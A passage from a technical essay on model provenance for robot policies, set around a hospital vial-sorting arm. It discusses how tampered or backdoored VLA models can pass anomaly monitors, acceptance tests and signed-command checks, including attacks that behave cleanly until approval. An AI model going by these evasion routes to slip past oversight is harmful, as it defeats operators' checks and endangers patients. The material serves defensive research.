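Learned predictors did much worse. They recognised dangerous situations with an AUROC of up to 0.864, but a predictor that never saw the proposed action also scored 0.864, so the score reflected the situation and not the action. When Bolla asked the predictors to rank 16 possible actions in the same situation, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560, barely better than chance. This matters for substitution because the approved and substituted models may differ only in what they do in the same situation.

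The exact simulator is also slow and needs very accurate object positions. On Bolla's hardware, it took 5 to 8 seconds when the proposed chunk was unsafe, while the robot executed each decision in a quarter of a second. In one set of tasks, a median error of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain.

Even a perfect and instant prediction would not be enough to catch the exchange of trays. The simulator would correctly predict that vial A ends up standing in tray 7 with nothing knocked over, but it could not identify that as an error without the pharmacist's list.

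The predictor may also be wrong or compromised. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but false prediction that makes an unsafe action look certified. If the vial arm's predictor ran on the same server as its policy, an intruder could replace both.

### Monitors for unusual behaviour

An anomaly monitor learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the robot departs from it. It doesn't need a list of forbidden actions, so it might catch a substituted model that no one had anticipated. The exchanged trays are hard for it to detect because the arm visits trays 3 and 7 every day, and each placement looks normal on its own.

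The closest evidence comes from *TMT* (2026), a study of VLA models that someone has tampered with so that they work normally until a hidden trigger appears. TMT is a detector that reads the numbers inside the policy as it computes each chunk. It learns the usual patterns from normal runs and raises an alarm when they change. Its developers fitted it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. They compared it with ten other detectors, including ReDiffuser, which they adapted to serve as an anomaly monitor:

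| Effect of the tampering | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | ReDiffuser: detected | ReDiffuser: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task disrupted | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Robot redirected to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| Gripper opened at the wrong time | 73.6% | 0% | 22.8% | 0% |

The percentages refer to whole runs. ReDiffuser caught every disrupted task but missed most of the redirected ones, in which the robot moved coherently towards the wrong goal through individually plausible actions. A substituted model would swap two trays in the same way. TMT did better, but at its false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a pharmacy arm that places 200 vials a day would stop unnecessarily about 17 times a day.

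Monitors do better on familiar tasks. When they had normal runs from all the tasks, ReDiffuser caught 69% of the redirected runs and TMT caught 95.4%. LogpZO, another anomaly monitor, caught 99.6% but raised false alarms in 11.6% of normal runs. The vial arm repeats one job all day, so these figures may be more relevant to it. On a real arm, TMT and a simpler anomaly monitor both caught every redirected run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. With only 30 runs per task, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

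The simulated results probably overstate TMT's performance somewhat. Its developers describe the comparison as post hoc, and one part of the detector relies on an earlier incident that another part has already caught. Without the dependent part, TMT detected only 15.2% of the runs with the mistimed gripper on unfamiliar tasks.

TMT also detects changes in a model's behaviour rather than verifying its provenance. It learns from normal runs of the tampered model itself, so a substituted model that exchanges trays from its first day may show no change. A detector fitted to the approved model might well detect a substitute's different internal patterns, but the study did not test this. Such a detector would also need trustworthy data about those patterns. If an intruder controls the server, the data it sends to the detector is no more reliable than the hash it reports for its model file.

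### Why acceptance tests do not settle a model's identity

The hospital could instead test the model before use and assume that any model that passes is the right one. Suppose an altered model deviates from the approved one on a fraction p of placements. One random test misses the alteration with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, the altered model has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests without deviating.

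Robot evaluations are usually smaller than that. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites one team's standard of 50 runs per task on hardware and 200 in simulation, for each policy and condition. The reverse calculation shows how much a clean record can rule out. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), if no failures occur in n tests, the highest plausible failure rate is about 1 − δ^(1/n), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

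| Tests without a deviation | Chance of missing p = 1/10,000 | Highest plausible deviation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 98.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.01% |

At ten seconds per placement, 30,000 tests would take the vial arm about 83 hours, which is slow but possible. If the altered model deviated once in a million placements, the same assurance would take three million tests, or almost a year of continuous work. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. If the deviation depends on something that never appears in the test room, more testing won't reveal it.

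The tester must also be able to recognise a deviation. A small difference doesn't prove that the model was substituted, because the approved model's own trajectories vary slightly from run to run. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that identifying a model from its responses is unreliable, because different policies can succeed at a task in very similar ways. The paper's solution is to build a hidden mark into the model during training.

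Behavioural tests have worked better for language models, whose customers may also suspect that a provider has switched models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes providers that replace the advertised model on every request from those that replace it on only some. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test that detects replacement on 10% of requests after a few hundred queries, while allowing for the many legitimate ways to run the same model. But if the model deviated on only one request in 10,000, there would be a 97% chance that 300 queries contained no altered response. The test also uses text responses, and no one has shown that it works on robot actions.

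### What anyone has tested

There appears to be no published test in which someone replaced the model on a deployed robot and ran the substitute against a full set of guardrails. The conclusion that a substitute could pass therefore rests on argument and on experiments in related settings. The TMT study comes close because it ran a tampered model on a real robot arm, but it tested detectors rather than a combination of speed limits, force limits and task checks. Karne and Balaji tested guards on policies that no one had tampered with.

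The gap fits a wider pattern in the research. Liu and colleagues' survey of embodied agents collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. The defences concentrate on checking actions and monitoring robots at run time, and the survey lists provenance as an open problem.

A software flaw can give an attacker the chance to replace a model. NIST's *CVE 2026 25874* (2026) records such a flaw in LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. The server that runs the policy accepted data over the network without checking who had sent it, and processed it in a way that could let the sender run programs on the server. Someone with that access could have replaced the model, though the record does not describe a case of anyone doing so.

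### Three thought cases

Provenance looks important in the exchange of trays because the substituted model does harm. It is less clear whether provenance matters when the substituted model's commands are as good as the original's.

Suppose the pharmacy's server breaks down and a technician runs an exact copy of the approved model on a laptop. Given the same images, settings and random noise, the copy computes the same commands, and the vials go into the right trays. Provenance doesn't affect whether those commands are correct, but it does affect what the hospital can expect next. Even if the laptop is safe, the hospital has no evidence of that. The hospital controls who may change the files on its server, but perhaps not on the laptop. The copy must also include the scaling statistics that *Same Weights, Different Robot* counts as part of the policy.

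Now suppose the developer releases a better version, and someone installs it before the hospital approves it. The approved model misplaces 20 vials in every 10,000, and the new one misplaces 5. A provenance check that refuses the new version would cause 15 more mistakes per 10,000 vials. Gates that test new versions can also reject good ones. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a gate for updated robot skills rejected about 22.5% of the sound versions, although the rate varied widely between runs.

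The hospital does not yet know that the new version is better. By a standard estimate, reliably detecting a difference this small would take roughly 9,000 test placements with each model. Small tests can mislead even about large differences. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives an example with 20 trials per policy, in which an 18-point difference in success still left a more than one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy was the better one. The new version might also be better on average but worse with one rare type of vial. Provenance matters here because the hospital's test results and approval apply only to the old version. The remedy is to keep the check, and to test and approve the new version quickly.

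Finally, suppose someone has altered the approved model, but the altered copy has so far behaved identically. Its record gives no reason to distrust it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that such a record cannot rule out later harm. An attacker who leaves the system's behaviour unchanged until it passes, and then intervenes, causes an expected number of extra failures of at least

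H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ).

H is the number of uninspected runs after approval, v is the failure rate once the attacker intervenes, p_clean is the normal failure rate, and γ is the highest chance that the test rejects a sound system. If the vial arm makes 1,000 placements after approval, with v = 5%, p_clean = 0.1% and γ = 10%, the result is 1,000 × 0.049 × 0.9, or about 44 extra mistakes. A stricter test does not reduce this number if it still passes sound systems at the same rate.

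Singh also simulated the attack on robots controlled by language models. In 34 of 36 episodes, commands issued after approval brought two robots closer together than a set threshold. The attacker interfered with the information the planner received rather than replacing the model, and Singh did not test VLA policies. In another experiment, a monitor that could withdraw approval cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, though the system also completed fewer tasks.

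Provenance matters most for the altered copy. A hash comparison does not depend on behaviour, so it can expose the change before the model makes a mistake, provided the hospital can trust the measurement. It cannot help if someone altered the model before the hospital approved it, because the hospital would then have recorded the hash of the altered file. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, warns that legitimate update channels can deliver malicious models, and that a compromised policy can still perform normally.

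## What counts as the authorised and unmodified model

Comparing hashes can expose an altered model only if the hospital has recorded the correct hash of the right files. The obvious choice is the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Any file with the same hash would then count as the approved model.

Checking only the hash of the weight file is too loose a test, because someone could edit the scaling statistics, which also determine how far the arm moves, without changing that hash. The test is also too strict, because saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash even though the arm would move exactly as before.

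### The executable policy

Jianwei Tai's *Same Weights, Different Robot* offers a wider definition. An executable policy is the model weights plus everything else that determines the physical action. Tai writes it as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

Π = (f_θ, I, Z, U_k, C).

- f_θ is the learned model with its weights θ.
- I is the software that prepares the camera images and the instruction.
- Z is the format of the model's scaled output.
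- U_k converts that output into physical units, using the set of statistics that the label k selects.
- C stands for the controller's conventions, such as how often it takes a new action and which value closes the gripper.

The policy computes an action in two stages:

z_t ~ f_θ(I(h_t)), then a_t = C(U_k(z_t)),

where h_t is everything the policy has observed up to time t. Tai counts two installations as the same policy only if they give the same probabilities of physical actions for every possible history. Identical weights don't guarantee this. If two sets of statistics turn even one possible output into different movements, the installations run different policies.

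In Tai's version of the conversion, an output of 0 stands for the low percentile and 1 for the high one:

U(z) = low + z × (high − low).

Suppose a warehouse arm is capped at 0.05 m per step, and its model outputs z = 0.75 for a sideways movement. The correct statistics run from −0.02 to 0.02 m, so the arm moves −0.02 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.010 m. With statistics from −0.05 to 0.05 m, copied from another data set, the same output moves it −0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.025 m. Both steps are within the cap, but after 20 such steps with the wrong statistics, the arm is 0.5 m from its starting point instead of 0.2 m.

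Tai derives the error directly from the two sets of statistics, where c marks the correct set and w the wrong one:

Δ(z) = (low_w − low_c) + z × [(high_w − low_w) − (high_c − low_c)].

For the warehouse arm, the error is −0.03 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.015 m. The formula does not include the model's weights, so an engineer can calculate the error before the robot moves, without running the model. The cap does not prevent this error, because even the highest output, z = 1, gives a step of exactly 0.05 m under the wrong statistics, which is still allowed.

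### Replays with the wrong statistics

Tai tested how much such errors matter in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. For each of four task sets, he took 30 recorded demonstrations and scaled their actions to the model's range with the correct statistics. He then converted the actions back with either the correct statistics or different ones, and replayed them from the same starting state. He kept only the demonstrations that succeeded with the correct statistics, so that any failure with different statistics would be due to the change in statistics.

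The other sets came from related data sets in the same workflow, which an engineer could easily select by mistake:

| Task set | Correct statistics | Least harmful substitute | Most harmful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28/28 | 8/28 | 2/28 |
| Spatial | 26/26 | 4/26 | 0/26 |
| Object | 28/28 | 0/28 | 0/28 |
| Long | 23/23 | 1/23 | 0/23 |

Partly wrong statistics also caused failures. When Tai moved the Goal statistics a quarter of the way towards the most harmful set, 17 of 28 replays succeeded, and when he moved them halfway, 7 did. All 28 succeeded when the correct statistics were replaced with an identical copy, so the replay software doesn't explain the failures. A reversed gripper doesn't explain them either, because the gripper's opening and closing values were the same in every set.

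The size of the error predicts the damage only roughly. In the Goal tasks, one substitute shifted the actions by 0.132 on average, in the simulator's units, and the robot succeeded 5 times, while another shifted them by 0.152 and it succeeded 8 times. Tai therefore treats a large shift as strong evidence that the robot has the wrong policy, but a small shift as ruling out a problem only in this one part of the policy.

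Tai ran these replays without a live model, a real robot, a safety filter or an attacker. A live model would respond to the gripper's actual position and might correct some of the error, or it might reach unfamiliar positions and do worse. The results show that the statistics alone can determine whether a task succeeds, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its own arm would fail.

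### What belongs on the list

If the statistics are part of the policy, the hospital has to record them alongside the weights. It can use a manifest, a signed list that identifies each file and setting in an approved executable policy by its hash.

For the vial arm, the list Tai recommends would include the hashes of the weights and the statistics file, the label that selects a record in that file, and which parts of each action the software should rescale. It would specify whether an action means a change in position or an absolute position, which value opens the gripper, and how long the controller holds each action. Because the policy produces actions in chunks, the list should also include the rule for executing them. It would also cover the image preparation, the camera's orientation and the joint data that the policy receives.

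The authorised model also includes the program that runs it. If π0's program stopped after three of its ten correction steps, the same weights would probably produce different movements.

A sensible rule is to list whatever can change the action that reaches the controller, and to protect the rest of the server in other ways. An intruder can change anything left off the list without causing a mismatch, which is a reason to include as much as possible. But every entry creates work, because a legitimate change to it requires a new approval. If the hospital listed the server's entire operating system, someone would have to sign a new manifest after every security patch.

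### How a developer signs a manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. The format treats a model's weights, configuration files and other parts as one unit (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a list of file paths and hashes. It signs the list with the developer's private key, then stores the list and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. To verify the model, the hospital's server hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small language model, where deleting one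 configuration file makes verification fail.

Signing the whole list prevents the kind of mix-up that Tai studied. If a developer sells policies for both the vial arm and the warehouse arm and signs each file separately, a technician could combine the weights for one arm with the statistics for the other, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat gives this as a drawback of per-file signing. With a single signature over the list, the statistics must be the ones the developer released with those weights.

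The signer can use a plain key, a certificate from an organisation's own authority, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore links the signature to an account the signer already has and records it in a public log, so the signer does not have to protect a long-lived private key.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue just before publication. A customer can therefore detect changes made after signing, but not tampering during training, because the signature would cover the already altered model.

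The format also lets the signer choose which files to sign. A robot developer could sign a folder that contains the weights but not the scaling statistics, and verification would then succeed with any statistics.

### Approval, expiry, revocation and rollback

The developer's signature shows where a policy came from. It does not show that the hospital has approved it, and the developer may have signed hundreds of others, including policies for warehouse arms. The hospital therefore needs its own signature on a manifest that names the policy, the arm and the period of use. Its server would accept a manifest M at time t only if

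the signatures are valid, t ≤ t_exp, M ∉ R, and v(M) ≥ v_min.

Here t_exp is the expiry date, R is the list of revoked manifests, v(M) is the version number, and v_min is the lowest version still allowed.

The expiry date stops a forgotten approval from lasting for ever. If the hospital approves the vial policy for 90 days, someone has to review it four times a year. The server needs a reliable clock, because an intruder who can set the time back can revive an expired approval.

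Revocation withdraws an approval early, for instance after the developer finds a dangerous fault. The command can be simple. In PyPI's *Agent Manifest SDK*, a tool for signing descriptions of software agents, an administrator enters the manifest's identifier, a reason and a name. Getting the revocation to every machine is harder. An intruder who blocks the server's network connection can keep it on an old list that doesn't include the revoked policy. The hospital can limit the delay by making each list expire quickly. If each list is valid for 24 hours, the server can keep using a revoked policy for at most a day, but the arm will also stop if an accidental network failure lasts longer than that.

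Version numbers protect against rollback, the reinstallation of an old policy. The signature on version 4 remains mathematically valid after version 5 fixes a fault in version 4, and an intruder who can't forge a signature may still have a copy of the old version. To prevent rollback, the server stores v_min, the lowest version it accepts, in a hardware counter that can only go up. After the hospital approves version 5 and raises the counter to 5, the server refuses version 4 even if its approval has not expired.

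Sometimes the old version turns out to be better. The counter can't go back down, so the hospital would have to reissue the version 4 files under a new manifest, as version 6. This is slightly awkward, but it means someone authorised must approve any return to an old policy.

### Weight Custody Manifests

An ordinary manifest lets a server recognise the wrong files but cannot force it to check. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and the customer's server can obtain the decryption key only by proving that it runs approved software.

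The manifest identifies the weights and lists the accepted measurements, which are hashes that a trusted component takes when it loads software or data. The developer and the custodian, who operates the service that releases the key, both sign it. The release works as follows:

1. The software that will run the model asks the custodian's key service for the decryption key.
2. The service replies with a nonce.
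3. The server's processor signs evidence that contains the nonce, the software's measurement and a new public key.
4. The service checks the evidence against the manifest, and encrypts the decryption key so that only the software behind that public key can read it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, adds that the permission is temporary. The software must renew it at set intervals or else stop serving the model and erase the key. Expiry and revocation then have a practical effect, provided the software behaves as specified.

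This would have prevented the technician from running the approved policy on a laptop, because the laptop would not have received the key. But an intruder could still run a different model on the server, because an unencrypted file needs no key. OPAQUE designed the system to protect the developer's property, and Siddique told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer." To rule out a substituted model, the arm would also need evidence that each chunk came from the software that received the key.

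The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and runs the key service and the model's software in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's run, the service released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic evidence from graphics processors, so they test the logic of the rules but not the hardware. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial data centres. Both articles concern business software, and no one appears to have tried the system on a robot.

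Siddique also warns that an approved measurement does not make software safe. An approved program could contain a function that exports the decrypted weights, and its evidence would still be valid.

### Compressed, extended, learning and remote models

A manifest works best for a policy that stays the same. Developers often compress a model to make it faster, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This rounds most of the weights and changes the hash. Recompiling a model for another processor can leave the weights unchanged but alter the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

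Under Tai's strict definition, any such difference that changes the physical action creates a new policy. It is safer for the hospital to give each version its own manifest than to accept every version whose actions stay within 0.1 mm of the approved model's on a set of test images. A malicious copy that deviates once in 10,000 placements would probably pass that test, so the test is better used only to decide how much more testing a version needs. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual proposal and not a standard, defines a signed record specifically for compressed models.

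Some programs compress or recompile a model every time they load it, so the version in memory differs from the file on disk even when that file has the approved hash. In that case, the manifest also has to specify the loading program and its settings.

An adapter raises a different problem. It is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. In a common design, the program replaces a weight matrix W with

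W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are two much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The original file still passes its hash check, although W′ may send vials to different trays. A server therefore has to refuse any file that is missing from the manifest, as well as any that has changed. If the hospital wants an adapter, its manifest should list the original weights, the adapter, and how strongly the program applies it.

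A policy that keeps learning has no fixed hash. Suppose the vial arm updates its weights every night from the day's placements. Testing for a one-in-10,000 deviation takes the arm about 83 hours, so three more updates would arrive before the first test ended. The hospital could collect the updates and approve a new version once a month, but it would lose some of the benefit of learning.

Alternatively, it could approve the learning process by signing the starting weights, the training program and the permitted data sources, then accepting any weights the process produced. That would keep out a file from elsewhere, but the process could still produce a bad policy. If someone mislabelled the trays for a day, the arm would learn the mistake overnight, and its new weights would still have a valid record of origin. I would be reluctant to call those weights approved in the same sense as a tested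 file.

When a provider runs the policy in its own data centre, the hospital has no file to hash. It knows a product name and perhaps a version number, but the provider can change the policy without changing either. A contract can require the provider to sign a manifest for each version and to keep the old version available until the hospital has approved the new one. Without evidence from the provider's machines, however, the hospital cannot confirm that the approved version is the one running and must trust the provider.

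### Who approves a policy

The developer knows how it trained and tested the weights, but it may never have seen the pharmacy. The company that installs the arm knows its cameras and controller, and the pharmacist knows which mistakes would hurt a patient. For the vial arm, the developer could reasonably sign for the origin of the weights, the installer for the statistics and controller settings, and the hospital for the use of the whole policy.

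The hospital should also separate approval from installation. If one administrator account can install a policy and sign its manifest, an intruder who takes over that account can do both. Keeping the signing key off the server and requiring a second person's signature make this harder. Neither measure ensures that the signers have looked at the test results.

Industrial security standards already allow more than one approver. *Compliance with Industrial Security Standards by Implementing Remote Attestation* (Kohnhäuser and Finster) summarises the relevant parts of IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. One requirement covers the keys or hashes a device uses to check its supplier's software. Another requires suppliers to let the equipment's owner (in the pharmacy, the hospital) decide which other sources of software to trust.

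### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, a date confirmed by a Northern Ireland Assembly document after the July 2026 amendments. The regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and make this information easily available at all times. Manufacturers must protect critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

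It is unclear how much of this applies to a learned policy. If an independent speed cap protects people whatever the policy does, a manufacturer could argue that safe operation requires the cap's software but not any particular policy. The duty to identify software would then cover the cap's software but not the policy. The duty to collect evidence of changes is broader, but it applies to software installed on the machine, and the vial arm's policy runs on a server in the next room.

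The EN 50742 standard describes a way to meet these requirements. According to IBF Solutions, it focuses on preventing outside interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions. That focus fits the narrower reading, in which a policy that swaps two trays at a safe speed matters little.

The regulation has extra rules for control systems that change their own behaviour. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer must prevent changes during learning that could create a hazard. The first rule comes closest to a check on commands, but it limits what the machine does, regardless of which model controls it.

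The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves the details to sector-specific law, to avoid overlaps between the two laws. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, and the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will move into the Machinery Regulation.

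The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the new rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the wait on behalf of European trade unions. They describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements continue to apply in the meantime. The new rules concern AI that performs a safety function, such as the forklift's brake. The vial arm's policy performs none, so the rules may not cover it even in 2028.

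### Vehicles, industrial robots and control systems

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in road vehicles and some other vehicles. It requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and to track which software versions belong to an approved vehicle type. An identification number can represent the software relevant to the approval. Inspectors must be able to read this number through a standard port, and the manufacturer must change it when an update affects the approval. This is close to a manifest with a version number, but the regulation does not cover tabletop robot arms.

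The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity as far as it affects the safety of an industrial robot. Like the standard's speed and force limits, this clause is meant to prevent injuries, so a misplaced vial that injures no one near the robot falls outside its purpose.

IEC 62443 goes further than the others on checking software. According to Kohnhäuser and Finster's summary, components must support integrity and authenticity checks on software, configuration and data, and record the results. At the two highest security levels, they must also report unauthorised changes automatically. Embedded devices must verify their software and configuration before using them, and continuous monitoring is also required. An engineer could apply these requirements to the vial arm's weights and statistics by treating them as software and configuration data.

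None of these rules requires a machine to check which model computed each command. They deal with installed software, updates and changes, and a machine can satisfy them with checks at start-up and at intervals afterwards. Kohnhäuser and Finster cite two standards from other industries that set such intervals. One, for North American power grids, requires a check for configuration changes at least every 35 days. The other, for payment cards, requires a comparison of critical files at least once a week. A robot running continuously at 50 actions per second would execute about 30 million actions in a week.

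## What a signed command or a signed mission proves

A weekly check of installed software gives a robot no evidence about the millions of actions it executes between checks. Each command can carry a signature that ties it to the holder of a key. A person can also sign a description of the whole job, so that the robot can refuse commands that fall outside it. A substituted model can still pass both checks if it can use the key and its commands stay within the described job.

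### A signed command, field by field

Suppose the pharmacy's server signs every chunk before sending it to the vial arm. The message m has four fields, and the server computes the signature σ over all of them with its private key sk:

m = (robot, n, t_exp, A) and σ = Sign_sk(m).

| Field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | vial-arm-1 | Sending one arm's chunk to another arm |
| Sequence number, n | 48,213 | Replaying an old chunk or changing the order of chunks |
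| Expiry, t_exp | 09:14:07.6 | Holding a chunk back and delivering it late |
| Action chunk, A | 50 actions | None by itself |
| Signature, σ | 64 bytes | Inventing a command or editing any of the other fields |

The arm executes the chunk only if

Verify_pk(m, σ) = 1, robot = vial-arm-1, n > n_last, and t ≤ t_exp,

where pk is the server's public key, n_last is the number of the last chunk it accepted, and t is the current time.

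The other fields work only because the signature covers them. If the server signed the chunk alone, an intruder could record the signed chunk and resend it with a new sequence number and a later expiry.

The robot's name matters when one server controls several machines. If the hospital buys a second arm and mounts it facing the other way, a chunk that makes the first arm carry a vial to tray 3 would make the second carry it somewhere else.

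The sequence number stops someone from replaying a recording of the chunk that lowers a vial into tray 3 when the tray is already full. The arm has to store the last number, n_last, so that it survives a power loss. If n_last went back to zero at every restart, only the expiry would protect the arm from old recordings.

A sequence number can't reveal a delay, because a chunk that someone holds back for ten seconds still has the next number. During those ten seconds, a technician may have moved the tray. If each chunk expires 600 ms after the server computes it, the arm rejects the late one, provided the server's and arm's clocks agree to well within 600 ms.

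Signing makes a message only slightly larger. If each action is seven four-byte numbers, a chunk of 50 actions is 1,400 bytes, and a signature in the common Ed25519 format adds less than 5%. But a signature doesn't hide the contents or guarantee delivery, so an intruder on the cable could still read the chunks or stop the arm by blocking them.

### Why a substituted model's commands have valid signatures

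The signing function takes a message and a key. Like the safety limit g(a, s), it does not take the model as an input.

Suppose the approved model computes a chunk at 9:59 that moves vial A towards tray 3, and the server signs it. At 10:00, someone replaces the model file on the server. At 10:01, the substituted model computes a chunk that moves vial B towards tray 3, where vial B doesn't belong. The same server program takes the 50 actions from memory, adds the arm's name, the next sequence number and an expiry, and signs the message with the same key. The message passes all four of the arm's checks.

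Keeping the key in a security chip wouldn't help. The chip prevents an intruder from copying the key, but it signs whatever the server's software gives it. Adding a fifth field with the model's hash wouldn't help either, because an intruder who controls that software can fill in the old hash. Closing the gap requires a signing key that only an attested model can use.

Signatures are still useful because they keep out machines without the key. If a vial ends up in the wrong tray, a log of signed chunks can show that the command came from the server rather than a laptop elsewhere in the building, so investigators know where to look.

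### What robot and drone links offer

Many robots use the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a set of open-source libraries that pass messages between a robot's programs. Most robotics engineers use it, according to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). ROS 2's security tools, called SROS 2, turn on protections in the underlying messaging standard that are off by default. Each program, or group of programs, receives a certificate and a signed list of the message channels it may read or write. The pharmacy could allow the policy server to write to the arm's command channel and refuse all other programs. The certificate belongs to the program, so it stays valid when the program loads another model.

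Many drones communicate with their ground stations through MAVLink, a compact message format. Its second version has an optional signature of 13 bytes, which is really a message authentication code:

| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | 1 byte | Identifies the radio or cable |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Exposes replayed messages |
| Tag | 6 bytes | Exposes altered or invented messages |

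To sign a MAVLink message, the sender hashes it together with a 32-byte secret key and keeps the first 48 bits as a tag. A random guess at the tag is right about once in 281 trillion attempts. The receiver rejects a message unless its timestamp is later than that of the previous message on the same link. Everyone who controls the drone shares the key, so a valid tag can't show which ground station sent a command. MAVLink doesn't encrypt messages, and its first version doesn't support signatures.

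Inside a machine, the controller and the motor drives usually communicate over a bus, a shared cable for short, frequent messages. On the widely used CAN bus, a message has a label for its content but no proof of its sender, and any device on the cable can send a message with any label. A checksum detects accidental errors, but its formula is public and uses no key, so an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a false message. Basic EtherCAT and Modbus don't authenticate senders either.

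Safety protocols for machine buses can be mistaken for command signing. PROFIsafe, for example, checks a counter, a time limit and an address, but it uses a checksum instead of a signature. It therefore protects against lost, late and misdirected messages, but not forged ones.

Some newer options do authenticate the sender. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, can sign and encrypt messages, and carmakers can add short authentication codes to CAN messages. A classic CAN message carries only 8 bytes of data, so a 4-byte code uses half of them. An attacker usually needs physical access to send messages on an internal bus, so protecting the network cable between the pharmacy's server and the arm is more urgent.

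### How often authentication is missing

No one appears to have published a count of deployed robots that authenticate their commands. Mayoral-Vilches argues that manufacturers avoid responsibility for security and leave it to buyers. *A Cryptography-Powered Infrastructure to Ensure the Integrity of Robot Workflows* (2021) cites a series of studies in which researchers found robots inadequately secured.

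Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. When Laflamme's findings came out in August 2026, The Hacker News could not verify which firmware versions fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The Modern Robotics article also covers robot vacuums that could send commands to one another and a robot dog with an open administration panel. These cases involve faults in particular products, so they don't show how common such faults are.

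The LeRobot flaw, CVE-2026-25874, is closer to the pharmacy's situation because LeRobot can also run the policy on a separate server, as Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes. According to NIST, the data travelled without authentication or encryption, and the flaw affected both the robot's program and the server. The record rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The server also let its client choose the model. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, a guide to the feature, explains that the server starts with no model loaded and that the robot's program specifies which one to load when it first connects. The guide shows no setting for authentication. In such a design, if the server doesn't check who is connecting, anyone who can reach it can choose the model. The guide's example accepts connections only from the same computer, which is much safer, but the feature exists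 partly so that the model can run on a different one.

It is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed. The history, as far as public records show it, is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A researcher reports the flaw to the LeRobot team |
| January 2026 | The team acknowledges the risk and says the code needs an almost complete rewrite |
| 27 February 2026 | The flaw becomes public |
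| 23 April 2026 | The official record appears, covering versions up to 0.5.1 |
| 7 July 2026 | Hugging Face releases version 0.6.0 |
| 16 July 2026 | The updated record still names no fixed version |

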